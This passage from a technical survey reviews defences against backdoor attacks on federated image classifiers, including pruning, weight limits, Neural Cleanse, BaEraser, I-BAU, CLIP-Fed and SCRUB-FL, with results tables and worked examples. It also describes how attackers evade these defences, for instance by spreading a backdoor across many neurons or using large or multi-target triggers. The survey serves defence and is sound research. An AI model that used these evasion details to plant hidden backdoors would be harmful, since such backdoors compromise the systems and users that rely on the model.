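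Pruning alone did not reliably remove the backdoor. Wu and colleagues tested 18 pairs of true and target digits on MNIST, with ten clients who each held only three of the ten digits. Pruning by ranking brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 10% in 5 of the 18 cases, and pruning by voting did so in 7. In all the other cases, the ASR stayed above 97%.

They therefore added a step that looks at weights. Once the server has removed the redundant neurons, they argue, most of those left support the correct label, so a backdoor needs unusually large weights to outvote them. The server calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the weights in the last convolutional layer and sets to zero every weight outside

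$$\mu - \Delta\sigma \;\le\; w \;\le\; \mu + \Delta\sigma .$$

It starts with a large $\Delta$ and lowers it until accuracy begins to drop. Between pruning and this step, the clients can fine-tune the model for about ten rounds. The table shows average results as percentages. The CIFAR-10 attack was distributed, with the trigger split among the attackers.

| Stage | Fashion-MNIST: clean accuracy | ASR | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | ASR |
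| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the attack | 88.1 | 99.7 | 72.4 | 87.6 |
| Pruning | 82.8 | 23.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 |
| Pruning and weight limits | 82.5 | 1.9 | 71.1 | 13.0 |
| Pruning, fine-tuning and weight limits | 86.4 | 6.4 | 71.5 | 32.7 |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 0.4 points but raised the ASR by almost 20 points. The attackers also take part in fine-tuning and can strengthen the backdoor again. The ASR varied widely around its average, depending on the target label. After pruning alone, it was 3.3% when the attackers wanted trucks labelled as deer and 87.6% when they wanted them labelled as cars.

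Limiting extreme weights can't replace pruning in a larger network. On MNIST, weight limits alone cut the average ASR to 3.2% in a network with 8 and 16 neurons in its two convolutional layers, but only to 42.5% in one with 20 and 50. Wu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in the larger network can use many neurons with ordinary weights instead of a few with extreme ones. But weight limits don't depend on what clients report. As the number of attackers grew, their false reports protected the backdoor neurons from pruning, yet the full procedure still removed most of the backdoor's effect on MNIST when more than half the clients were malicious.

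FedCleanse also seems to take this approach. Wehbi and colleagues describe a method that appears to be FedCleanse, in which clients vote on which neurons matter most for the main task and the server suppresses neurons that may be linked to the backdoor. They object that suppressing too many neurons reduces accuracy, and that an attacker can evade the method by spreading the backdoor over many neurons.

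### How pruning compares with other methods

Three of the four people who wrote the 2022 paper later worked on the subtraction method, and a 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues compared that method with six alternatives. The figures are changes in percentage points, so the best result is a large fall in ASR with little or no fall in clean accuracy.

| Method | MNIST: clean accuracy | ASR | Fashion-MNIST: clean accuracy | ASR | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | ASR |
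| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-Pruning | −1.6 | −56.8 | −2.3 | −54.5 | −13.2 | −45.1 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | −1.5 | −97.6 | −2.4 | −96.9 | −14.4 | −70.1 |
| Generative Distribution Modeling | −1.8 | −60.0 | −2.8 | −53.5 | −12.9 | −53.8 |
| BaEraser | −0.8 | −98.9 | −0.7 | −98.5 | −9.2 | −91.0 |
| Neural Cleanse | −5.3 | −95.9 | −1.3 | −5.0 | −4.7 | −39.7 |
| Federated pruning | −1.4 | −95.0 | −1.7 | −93.3 | −0.9 | −54.9 |
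| Subtraction and distillation | −0.2 | −98.6 | −0.2 | −98.7 | +0.7 | −94.0 |

On CIFAR-10, federated pruning reduced the attack success rate more than Fine-Pruning did, but neither method removed the backdoor. Federated pruning lost 0.9 points of accuracy, compared with 13.2 for Fine-Pruning. If Fine-Pruning started from the 96.2% attack success rate in the paper's main CIFAR-10 test, the attack still succeeded about 51% of the time afterward.

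Wu and colleagues made this comparison in support of their own method, and its rows may not come from the same experiment. Every figure for federated pruning and Neural Cleanse equals the corresponding difference in the 2022 paper, which used VGG11 on CIFAR-10, uneven data and a distributed attack. The figures for subtraction match the 2024 tests, which used VGG16, evenly mixed data and a single attacker whom the server had already identified. The table therefore can't show how much better subtraction would do against the same attack.

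Fine-Pruning's results also depend on how the defender sets it up. In 2026, Wehbi and colleagues got its average ASR on CIFAR-10 below 10%, but accuracy fell by about nine points. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024), which compares a pruning method on a centrally trained model and a federated one, concludes that pruning alone may not work well in the federated case.

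### Keeping the neurons

A defender can also change how neurons behave without removing any. *FLAIN* (2024), the closest of these methods to pruning, flips the weight updates of neurons with low activation.

Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, put an upper limit on activations because poisoned inputs often produce abnormally large ones. In the four-neuron model, capping neuron 4 at 1 leaves roadworks signs unaffected. A stop sign with a yellow square now scores 2 for "stop" and 1.5 for "speed limit", so the model reads it correctly. But the model misreads a give-way sign with the square as "roadworks", which scores 2.5, although this isn't the answer the attacker wanted. The cap would also do nothing if the trigger worked without an unusually large activation.

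Bi and Li choose the caps $\mathcal{Z}$ by minimising

$$H(\mathcal{Z}, \lambda) = \sum_{x,\,c}\bigl[\overline{G}_c(x;\mathcal{Z}) - G_c(x)\bigr]^2 + \lambda \sum_{l} \lVert z_l \rVert_2 ,$$

where $G_c(x)$ and $\overline{G}_c(x;\mathcal{Z})$ are the scores for class $c$ without and with the caps, and $z_l$ holds the caps for layer $l$. The first term keeps the model's answers as they were, and the second pushes the caps down. The server raises $\lambda$ while the loss of accuracy stays within a set limit and lowers it otherwise. It needs no real data: Bi and Li used 10,000 images from the image generator Dall-E, and matching the model's own scores means that wrong labels on those images do no harm.

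The server adjusts the caps after every round but doesn't send them to the clients until training ends, so that attackers can't train around them. With ten clients, two of them malicious, and evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data, the ASR of a simple patch fell from 96.5% to 29.25%, while accuracy fell by 3.5 points. A blended trigger's ASR fell from 90.04% to 41.27%. These reductions are substantial but leave a usable backdoor. The method did much better against the attack Bi and Li mainly designed it for, in which an attacker poisons the server's synthetic images. In one such test, the ASR fell from 92.67% to 4.68%. Federated pruning left the ASR between 62% and 87% in their tests of that attack.

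*BadCleaner* (2024) uses distillation to draw the model's attention away from the trigger, much as *Forgetting to Witness* does. An earlier method, Neural Attention Distillation, also matches a student's attention maps to a teacher's, as *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) explains. BadCleaner uses several teachers and a small amount of unlabelled clean data. Its abstract claims lower attack success rates with no loss of performance but gives no figures. If true, avoiding that loss would be a large improvement on Neural Attention Distillation, which lost 14.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Wu and colleagues' table.

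CLIP-Fed, from Gai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, takes its guidance from outside the federation. CLIP is a model that learned from pictures paired with text, so it has its own idea of what a truck looks like and has never seen the clients' data. In each round the server first filters the clients' models by clustering, much as FLAME does, and then retrains the combined model to agree with CLIP. One of the training terms is

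$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(v, e_c)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{k \neq c}\exp\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(v, e_k)/\tau\bigr)} .$$

Here $v$ is the global model's representation of an image of class $c$, $e_c$ and $e_k$ are CLIP's text representations of classes $c$ and $k$, and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Training moves $v$ towards the text representation of its own class and away from those of the others. A second term does the same with CLIP's image representations, and a distillation step then brings the model's predictions closer to CLIP's.

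CLIP-Fed's server generates images from prompts such as a frog partly hidden by leaves, and adds noise at the frequencies that visible triggers disturb most. On CIFAR-10, a patch backdoor's attack success rate was 2.77% with CLIP-Fed and 96.11% with plain FedAvg. FLAME reduced it to 3.55% in the same test, so CLIP-Fed's main advantage over FLAME was accuracy, at 81.50% instead of 70.75%. CLIP-Fed's filter also relies on most clients being honest.

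In *Fed-CBE*, Li, Shen and colleagues move backdoor removal to the clients, in three steps. Clients periodically reset alternating layers of the model to break up a backdoor that attackers have built over many rounds. They then train the model to spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, so that no wrong class is more likely than another. For example, if the model gives a stop sign a 70% chance of being "stop" and there are three other classes, each should get 10%. Finally, each client restores accuracy by distilling from its own earlier models.

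Clients need their own labelled data and saved copies of those models, but no knowledge of the trigger. Li and colleagues report near-zero attack success rates in most settings on three datasets, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. The server must rely on honest clients to do the work, since a malicious client can skip it.

*One-Shot Backdoor Removal for Federated Learning* (2024) combines anomaly detection with a special way of aggregating updates, all within one update cycle. Despite its title, it doesn't repair neurons, so it is closer to an aggregation-time defence.

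### Is entanglement real?

Neuron entanglement is plausible, but the evidence for it in these federated studies is indirect. Wu and colleagues (2022) infer that the ordinary task and the backdoor sometimes use the same neurons from the order in which accuracy and the attack success rate fell during pruning. When the target digit was 2, pruning stopped the backdoor before accuracy dropped, but when it was 0, accuracy dropped first.

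Accuracy may also fall because the server ranks the neurons poorly. Suppose one neuron serves only the backdoor but has an average clean activation of 0.2, perhaps because it responds weakly to many ordinary images, and another serves only a rare class and averages 0.1. The server removes the rare-class neuron first because its activation is lower, and accuracy falls even though no neuron serves both the backdoor and ordinary classification. A better ranking would remove the backdoor without lowering accuracy.

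Wehbi and colleagues report that Fine-Pruning reduced accuracy on traffic signs from the undefended model's 96% to 42%, and they attribute the loss to entanglement. They didn't measure individual neurons either, and the loss could also come from pruning too many neurons or from poor fine-tuning. Accuracy fell even further, to 37%, when they used Neural Cleanse to unlearn an estimated trigger. Because an unlearning method also lost this much accuracy, the loss is weak evidence of a problem specific to pruning. *Fed-CBE* also cites "deep entanglement" between backdoor and main-task parameters as a cause of lost accuracy.

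Researchers could test this directly because they plant the backdoors themselves. They could switch off one neuron at a time and record the ASR and the accuracy on each class. In the four-neuron model, switching off neuron 4 would reduce both the ASR and the accuracy on roadworks signs. For a backdoor spread over many neurons, they would also need to switch off groups, since removing any single neuron might change very little.

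Wehbi and colleagues argue that unlearning avoids entanglement because it changes what the neurons have learned instead of removing them. It can be more precise, since pruning neuron 4 removes both of its outgoing weights, while gradient-based training could reduce only the weight to "speed limit". With that weight at 0, the model classifies all clean signs correctly, and the yellow square never makes it give the attacker's answer. However, it now classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as "roadworks".

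But gradient-based training won't necessarily target that weight. It might also weaken neuron 4's response to yellow. If the response to a roadworks sign fell from 1 to 0.4, the model would score the sign 1.9 for "roadworks" and 2 for "give way", and misread it as it did after pruning. Training on the reference set should prevent this, provided the set contains enough roadworks signs. The German traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes, so a reference set of 500 images has fewer than 12 per class on average.

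The results suggest that unlearning reduces the loss of accuracy but doesn't eliminate it. BaEraser, which uses gradient ascent to unlearn a recovered trigger, lost 9.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Wu and colleagues' comparison. SCRUB-FL's accuracy was about four points below the undefended model's on CIFAR-10 and five below on traffic signs. Unlike Fine-Pruning, both methods also need inputs that make the model respond as it would to the real trigger.

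## How can a model unlearn a trigger that the server has never seen?

Machine unlearning usually starts from a known subset of the training data, as in the definition in *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). A federated server never saw the poisoned images, so it has no such subset. To remove the backdoor, the server must first estimate which inputs activate it, then train the model to respond to them differently.

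Neural Cleanse, BaEraser and I-BAU all do this for a model in the hands of a single owner who has some clean data.

### Finding the smallest patch that works

A trigger has to work on almost any image. In a backdoored model, a small change is therefore enough to turn every image into the target label, while turning every image into some other label takes a much larger one. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, used this difference to find both the target label and an approximate trigger. Their method lays a candidate patch over an image $x$:

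$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta .$$

$\Delta$ holds the patch's colours. The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original colour and 1 replaces it completely. For a candidate label $y_t$, the defender looks for the patch that minimises

$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell\bigl(y_t, f(x')\bigr) + \lambda\,|m| ,$$

where $X$ is a set of clean images, $f$ is the model and $\ell$ is the classification loss. The first term is low when the model gives patched images the label $y_t$. The second adds up the mask values, so it favours small patches. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images.

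The defender doesn't know the target label, so it repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes of the patches. Suppose a traffic-sign model has ten classes, and the patches cover 16, 49, 54, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 75 pixels. The median is 61. The median distance from that median, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 6. The anomaly index for label $c$ with patch size $s_c$ is

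$$a_c = \frac{|s_c - \mathrm{median}|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}} ,$$

where the constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. The smallest patch has an index of 45 / 8.9, or about 5.1, and the next smallest has 1.3. Wang and colleagues treat a label as infected if its patch is unusually small and its index is above 2.

In the experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean models had one below 2. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the test also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. Searching for a patch in that model took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. A shortcut that ran the full search on only 200 labels reduced this to 1.3 hours.

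To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training images (all of them for the small PubFig face dataset), stamped the estimated patch on a fifth of these and kept the correct labels. They then trained the model on this set for one epoch. For comparison, they repeated the training with the real trigger and with clean images only. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

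| Model | Before | Estimated trigger | Real trigger | Clean images only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 93.4 |
| German traffic signs | 97.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 95.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.2 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 95.1 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.0 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 99.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

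In the first four models, training on clean images hardly affected the backdoor, as in the experiments on further honest training. Training with the estimated trigger added to a fifth of the images removed most of the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell most on traffic signs, from 96.5% to 92.9%.

For the last two models, the estimated triggers looked quite unlike the real ones. Their masks were in different parts of the image and were about an eleventh and a sixth the size of the originals. Unlearning still worked, but these backdoors were fragile. Clean images alone removed most of their effect, so these results are weak evidence that a poor estimate is good enough.

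### Recovering many patterns

Neural Cleanse returns one patch per label, although a model may respond to a whole family of similar patterns. BaEraser, which Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, introduced, trains generators that turn random noise into many different patterns. For each candidate label $y$, it uses several generators $G_i$, each with its own threshold $\varepsilon_i$ between 0 and 1. On a batch of $b$ clean images, each generator minimises

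$$\mathcal{L}_R = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\Bigl[\max\bigl(0,\ \varepsilon_i - F_y(x + G_i(\delta))\bigr) - \eta\, H_i\bigl(G_i(\delta);\delta'\bigr)\Bigr] .$$

$F_y$ is the probability that the model gives to label $y$, and $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are random noise. With a threshold of 0.8, a pattern that produces a probability of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.2. A pattern that produces 0.9 has no penalty, so making it stronger brings no further benefit. The second term, weighted by $\eta$, comes from an estimator of mutual information and rewards the generator for producing more varied patterns.

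BaEraser keeps only patterns that work on a large enough share of the images. Liu and colleagues argue that this separates triggers from adversarial examples, which fool a model on one particular image. But some perturbations fool even a model with no backdoor on many images, so a pattern that passes this test may be a weakness that no attacker planted.

In the main experiments, the defender had clean images equal in number to 5% of the training set. With 1%, or 500 images, BaEraser still lowered the ASR by up to 98%. Across nine attack settings on CIFAR-10, BaEraser left an average ASR of 8.2%, with the same loss of accuracy that Wu and colleagues reported. The BaEraser paper's abstract reports an average ASR reduction of 99% over four datasets, but the average reduction in the paper's results is about 95 percentage points.

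### Training against the worst pattern

The third method combines the search and the repair in one problem and never has to guess the target label. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le C}\ H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\bigr) .$$

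The inner problem is to find the pattern $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that most increases the loss on the correct labels $y_i$ when added to all $n$ clean images, regardless of which wrong labels the model gives. The outer problem is to adjust the weights $\theta$ to make the loss under that worst pattern as low as possible. In a backdoored model, the worst pattern is likely to resemble the trigger, because the attacker trained the model to give a wrong answer whenever the trigger appears.

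Using one pattern for all images makes this easier than ordinary adversarial training, which looks for a separate perturbation for each image. Zeng and colleagues prove bounds on how much worse a model can do on new images than on the $n$ images it trained on. For linear models, one term of the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The corresponding term for ordinary adversarial training has an extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in an image. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values.

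The simplest procedure would find the worst pattern, train the model against it and start again. When Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times, the ASR fell slowly and erratically. Each step treats the pattern as fixed, but the worst pattern changes as the model changes. Their algorithm, I-BAU, takes this into account:

$$\nabla \psi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta H + (\nabla_\theta\, \delta)^{\top}\, \nabla_\delta H .$$

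The first term is the usual gradient with the pattern held fixed. The second estimates how the worst pattern would change when the weights change, and how that would affect the loss. If the inner search found an exact maximum inside the permitted region, $\nabla_\delta H$ would be zero and so would the second term. The second term matters because a practical search stops before reaching that maximum.

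I-BAU also needs less clean data than Neural Cleanse. Zeng and colleagues tested both on a CIFAR-10 model with a watermark trigger. The model started with a clean accuracy of 84.9% and an ASR of 99.96%. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Clean images | Neural Cleanse: clean accuracy | ASR | I-BAU: clean accuracy | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 81.8 | 6.0 | 83.6 | 3.4 |
| 2,500 | 78.4 | 6.5 | 82.2 | 7.0 |
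| 500 | 78.2 | 25.7 | 80.1 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 84.1 | 99.9 | 76.9 | 4.0 |

These figures are for a single trigger, and I-BAU did worse on some others. With 5,000 images, a trigger designed to avoid unusual frequencies still had an ASR of 18.3%. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, Zeng and colleagues reported I-BAU's results at the point where its accuracy had fallen to that of the most effective rival method. This makes the comparison fairer, but a server cleaning a real model would have no rival's accuracy to use as a stopping point.

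I-BAU took an average of 7.8 seconds to bring the attack success rate below 20% on German traffic signs, compared with 1,865 seconds for Neural Cleanse, which has to search for a trigger for each of the 43 labels separately.

### Three ways to change the answer

Once the server has inputs that activate the backdoor, it has to choose what the model should answer instead. An experiment in *DoBlock*, by Tan, Li and colleagues, shows why it makes sense to target the link between trigger and label. They trained federated models on digits from several sources, and the attacker used triggers, false labels or both. The ASR was 1.4% when triggers were paired with correct labels and 99.4% when they were paired with false ones. A trigger is harmless if the model has learned to give the correct label when the trigger is present, but the experiment didn't test whether correct labels can undo an existing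 link.

Researchers have used three training objectives to break that link. BaEraser uses gradient ascent, which raises the loss for the target label. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU use relabelling, which trains the model to give the true label. SCRUB-FL trains the model to give every class the same probability.

Suppose a model with ten classes sees a stop sign with a yellow square. It gives the target label, "speed limit", a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine classes, so "stop" gets about 0.0011. These probabilities come from raw scores, or logits. If $z_k$ is the score for class $k$, $p_k$ its probability and $q_k$ the probability that the training target assigns to it, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

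$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k .$$

For the target label, "speed limit", the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 under gradient ascent, which moves the score in the direction that increases the loss. It is 0.99 − 0 = 0.99 under relabelling and 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 with a uniform target. All three methods lower the score, but gradient ascent does so much more slowly than the other two.

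| Objective | Loss to minimise | Size of gradient on target score | First change in score for "stop" | Steps until target is below 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | $\log p_{\text{target}}$ | 0.01 | +0.001 | about 95 |
| Relabelling | $-\log p_{\text{true}}$ | 0.99 | +0.999 | 4 |
| Uniform target | $-\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_k \log p_k$ | 0.89 | +0.099 | 6 |

The last two columns assume steps of size 1 applied directly to the ten scores. A real network can change its scores only through weights that many images share, so the table shows relative speeds and can't predict training times.

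Gradient ascent starts slowly because the model is almost certain of the target label, which leaves the loss nearly flat. The size of the gradient is $1 - p_{\text{target}}$, so it grows as the backdoor weakens, reaching 0.5 when the target's probability is 50% and 0.999 when it is 0.1%. The gradient is therefore largest after the trigger has stopped working, and ascent has no natural stopping point because $\log p_{\text{target}}$ has no lower limit. The defender has to choose a number of steps or add something that resists further change. Liu and colleagues found that the last reductions in ASR lowered accuracy more than the first ones, which fits this pattern.

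Ascent can still restore the right answer. It raises each of the other scores in proportion to that class's current probability, and "stop" may well be the model's second choice because the octagon is still in the picture. If "stop" had 0.008 of the remaining 0.01 probability and the other eight classes had 0.00025 each, the first step would raise the score for "stop" 32 times as much as the score for each of those eight. In examples that Liu and colleagues show, predictions on triggered images moved to the correct class within eight iterations.

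Relabelling is the only one of the three that trains directly for the right answer, and its gradient fades once the model gives that answer. But it needs true labels. The server has these if it adds an estimated pattern to labelled reference images, because a stop sign with a patch is still a stop sign, but not if a generator produces whole images that don't clearly show anything.

A uniform target avoids this problem, since the server doesn't need to know what an image shows. Its gradient also falls to zero once every class has a probability of 0.1, so training has a natural stopping point. But it treats the correct class like any other. If the model has recovered enough to give "stop" a probability of 0.6, the gradient for that class is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and training pushes the probability back down. When the probabilities are nearly equal, tiny differences between scores decide the label,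 so the triggered stop sign may still get the wrong one.

### Getting labels without the clients' data

Wehbi and colleagues describe a federated method, apparently ADFL, in which the server trains a generative adversarial network (GAN). One network in the GAN makes images, and another learns to distinguish them from examples. The GAN produces images that reflect the backdoor in the global model, and a clean reference model labels them. The server then uses knowledge distillation to train the backdoor out of the global model. The subtraction method also uses distillation, but its teacher is the poisoned model and its images are clean.

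Distillation can break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label even if the reference model makes mistakes. Suppose the reference model labels 70% of the generated images correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine classes. Only about 3% of the images then get the attacker's label, so distillation still pushes the global model away from that label. The global model would also learn wrong labels for another 27% of the images, so it would classify fewer triggered inputs correctly.

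Wehbi and colleagues object to keeping clean data on the server, the same objection Hu and colleagues made to FLTrust. They add that the method fails if the GAN doesn't learn the backdoor pattern. The first objection applies to some extent to all these methods, including SCRUB-FL. A shortage of data may also explain why Neural Cleanse did badly in the federated tests of alternatives to pruning. On German traffic signs, it left the model with 92.9% accuracy on clean data when Wang and colleagues used about 3,500 images for unlearning, but only 37% when Wehbi and colleagues tested it. The two tests also used different models and attacks.

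### Protecting the ordinary task

A model can satisfy a forgetting loss in useless ways. One that gives every image equal probabilities meets a uniform target perfectly, and one that never answers "speed limit" satisfies gradient ascent. The server therefore adds a preservation loss, which trains the model to give clean reference images their correct labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}} .$$

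In the traffic-sign example, let the score for "speed limit" include a baseline $b$, which applies to every image, and the weight $v$, which applies only when a yellow square is present. On a triggered image, $b$ and $v$ have equal gradients, so with a uniform target and a step size of 0.1, the first step lowers both by 0.089. Lowering $v$ weakens the backdoor, but lowering $b$ makes the model more likely to miss ordinary speed-limit signs.

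Clean speed-limit signs in the reference set push $b$ back up. They have no effect on $v$, just as in honest training. Here that helps the defender, because preserving the ordinary task doesn't restore the trigger's weight.

Real networks don't separate the two so neatly, and BaEraser needs a further safeguard. Its full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_U = \alpha\bigl[\mathrm{CE}(F(x_c),y_c) - \mathrm{CE}(F(x_b),y_b)\bigr] + \beta\sum_k \omega_k\,\lvert\theta_k - \theta_{0,k}\rvert .$$

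Here $x_c$ is a clean image with its correct label $y_c$, and $x_b$ is an image with an estimated trigger and the target label $y_b$. CE is the cross-entropy loss. Minimising the bracket preserves the clean answer and raises the loss on the attacker's. The last term penalises each weight $\theta_k$ for moving away from its original value $\theta_{0,k}$. The penalty is larger for weights that strongly affect the clean loss, since

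$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{N}\left|\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}(F(x_c),y_c)}{\partial \theta_k}\right| ,$$

where $N$ is the number of clean images. Liu and colleagues varied the ratio of $\beta$ to $\alpha$ to see how much the penalty matters. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in per cent for a simple patch and for TrojanNN, an attack that chooses a trigger to activate particular neurons. Both models had a clean accuracy of about 84% before unlearning.

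| $\beta/\alpha$ | Patch: clean accuracy | ASR | TrojanNN: clean accuracy | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 77.8 | 2.2 | 62.8 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 79.1 | 7.9 | 71.3 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 80.5 | 10.0 | 75.6 | 30.4 |

At the lowest ratio, the penalty is almost absent but the clean loss remains. The TrojanNN model still lost 21 points of accuracy there, so training on a small reference set was not enough to protect the ordinary task. A strong penalty preserved 13 of those points but left a backdoor that worked on almost a third of images. A server operator without the real trigger could measure only accuracy, and so might choose the setting that removed the least of the backdoor.

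### When the estimate is wrong

The gradient for $v$ is the gradient on the target score multiplied by $s$, which measures how strongly the input activates the trigger's weight. If an estimated pattern activates this weight half as strongly as the real trigger, $s$ is 0.5 and each step removes less of the backdoor. If the pattern doesn't activate it at all, $s$ is 0 and training leaves $v$ unchanged. Training still changes other weights, so the model can lose accuracy while keeping the backdoor.

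If the server's estimate of the trigger is wrong, testing the model only with that estimate can also make a working backdoor look nearly gone. Wang and colleagues pruned the 30% of neurons in a layer of the Trojan Square model that responded most to the estimated trigger. The ASR of the estimated trigger fell to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

An estimated trigger can include ordinary features of a class. For example, the smallest pattern that turns every image into "speed limit" might contain part of a round red border. Relabelling does limited harm here, because it trains the model to classify a stop sign with a red arc as a stop sign. But gradient ascent trains the model to avoid "speed limit" for images with a red arc, which real speed-limit signs also have.

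With a uniform target, the damage depends on the balance between the two losses. Suppose the generated images are so broad that some are indistinguishable from ordinary ones, and such an image is equally common in the forgetting and reference sets. The best compromise for the model is a weighted average of the two targets:

$$p = \frac{\lambda\,u + y}{\lambda + 1} ,$$

where $u$ gives each class 0.1 and $y$ gives the correct class 1. With Wehbi and colleagues' weight of $\lambda = 3$, the correct class ends up with a probability of 0.325 and each of the others with 0.075. The model still gives the right answer, but with much less confidence. If the reference set has no images of that kind, such as signs covered in snow, nothing opposes the forgetting loss and the probabilities all move towards 0.1.

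Even an accurate estimate may cover only one of several triggers. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers in a traffic-sign model, each a white square in a different position, all with the same target label. One round of searching and unlearning removed only one trigger, but three rounds reduced the success rates of all nine to below 5%.

Attacks with several target labels can make the outlier test unreliable, because it compares each label with the rest and assumes that most are clean. On traffic signs, the test became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. The search still found the right patches, and when Wang and colleagues infected every label and then unlearned the estimated trigger for each one, the average ASR fell to 2.83%. A server that suspects a One-to-N attack could therefore skip the test and treat every label as infected. This may reduce accuracy only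 slightly, because unlearning the patches for falsely flagged labels in two face-recognition models lowered it by less than one percentage point.

Zeng and colleagues tested a harder case on CIFAR-10, with seven kinds of trigger for seven of the ten labels. Neural Cleanse detected nothing. I-BAU, which doesn't look for a target label, cut the average ASR from 98.4% to 13.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 86.0% to 77.4%. They also tested a trigger that shifts every image to the next class, so all ten labels are targets. The ASR was 82.9% after Neural Cleanse and 10.5% after I-BAU.

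Large triggers can also escape the outlier test, because their patches are not unusually small. Wang and colleagues could not detect square triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels on traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels. An N-to-One attack might escape the test in the same way if its pieces together cover a large enough area, since the search has to reproduce all of them to activate the backdoor.

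A backdoor that works only on certain classes is also harder to find. If a yellow square affects only stop signs, a patch that has to convert every kind of sign won't look unusually small. Wang and colleagues therefore search each pair of source and target labels separately, which worked on handwritten digits. For 43 traffic signs, this takes 1,806 searches instead of 43, and each of the 1,806 has clean images from only one class. SCRUB-FL is designed to avoid searching the finished model by having clients collect suspicious examples during training.

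## How does SCRUB-FL gather evidence of triggers and use it after training?

Searching a finished model for its trigger is hard, but during training the poisoned images are still on the malicious clients' devices. In SCRUB-FL, every client looks for suspicious images in its own data, trains a small image generator on them and sends the server the generator, so it doesn't have to send any images. The server combines the generators and, after training, uses the combined generator to make images for unlearning.

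In each training round, Wehbi and colleagues have the clients and server do the following.

1. Each client trains the classifier on its own data, as in federated averaging.
2. It runs its images through the updated classifier and applies two tests to each class, which flag some images as suspicious.
3. It trains a generator on every image that either test flagged.
4. It sends the server both the classifier and the generator.
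5. The server averages the classifiers as usual and takes a simple average of the generators.

After the last round, the server works alone.

6. It uses the averaged generator to make a set of synthetic images.
7. It trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on these images and the correct answers on a clean reference set.

The experiments used these settings.

| Setting | Value |
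| --- | --- |
| Clients | 100, of whom 20 train in each round |
| Rounds | 300 on CIFAR-10, 200 on German traffic signs |
| Classifier training on each client | 10 epochs, learning rate 0.01 |
| Division of data | Uneven ($\alpha = 0.5$) |
| Malicious clients | 20%, 30% or 40%, each poisoning 30% of its data |
| Spectral threshold | 1.5 standard deviations above the class mean |
| Clusters per class | 2 |
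| Generator training on each client | 20 epochs per round |
| Unlearning | 1,000 generated and 500 reference images, 10 epochs, learning rate 0.001 |
| Weight on forgetting | 3 |

### Two tests for suspicious images

Both tests compare representations, the patterns of activity that images produce in a hidden layer. A backdoored model labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of its shape and number, but it gives a triggered stop sign the same label because of the yellow square. The two images should therefore produce different representations.

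The first test comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. For each class, the client finds the direction $v$ along which the representations vary most. It then scores image $j$ by how far its representation $h_j$ lies from the class average $\bar h$ in that direction:

$$s_j = (h_j - \bar h)^{\top} v .$$

If the class contains a group of triggered images, the difference between that group and the rest may be the largest source of variation, in which case $v$ points from one to the other. SCRUB-FL flags every image with a score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the class mean.

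Unlike Tran and colleagues, Wehbi and colleagues don't square the score. Its sign is arbitrary, because $v$ and $-v$ describe the same line and a computer may return either. Triggered images can therefore have very low scores as easily as very high ones, and a test that flags only high scores would miss the low ones. The SCRUB-FL code may handle this in a way that isn't in the paper's formulas.

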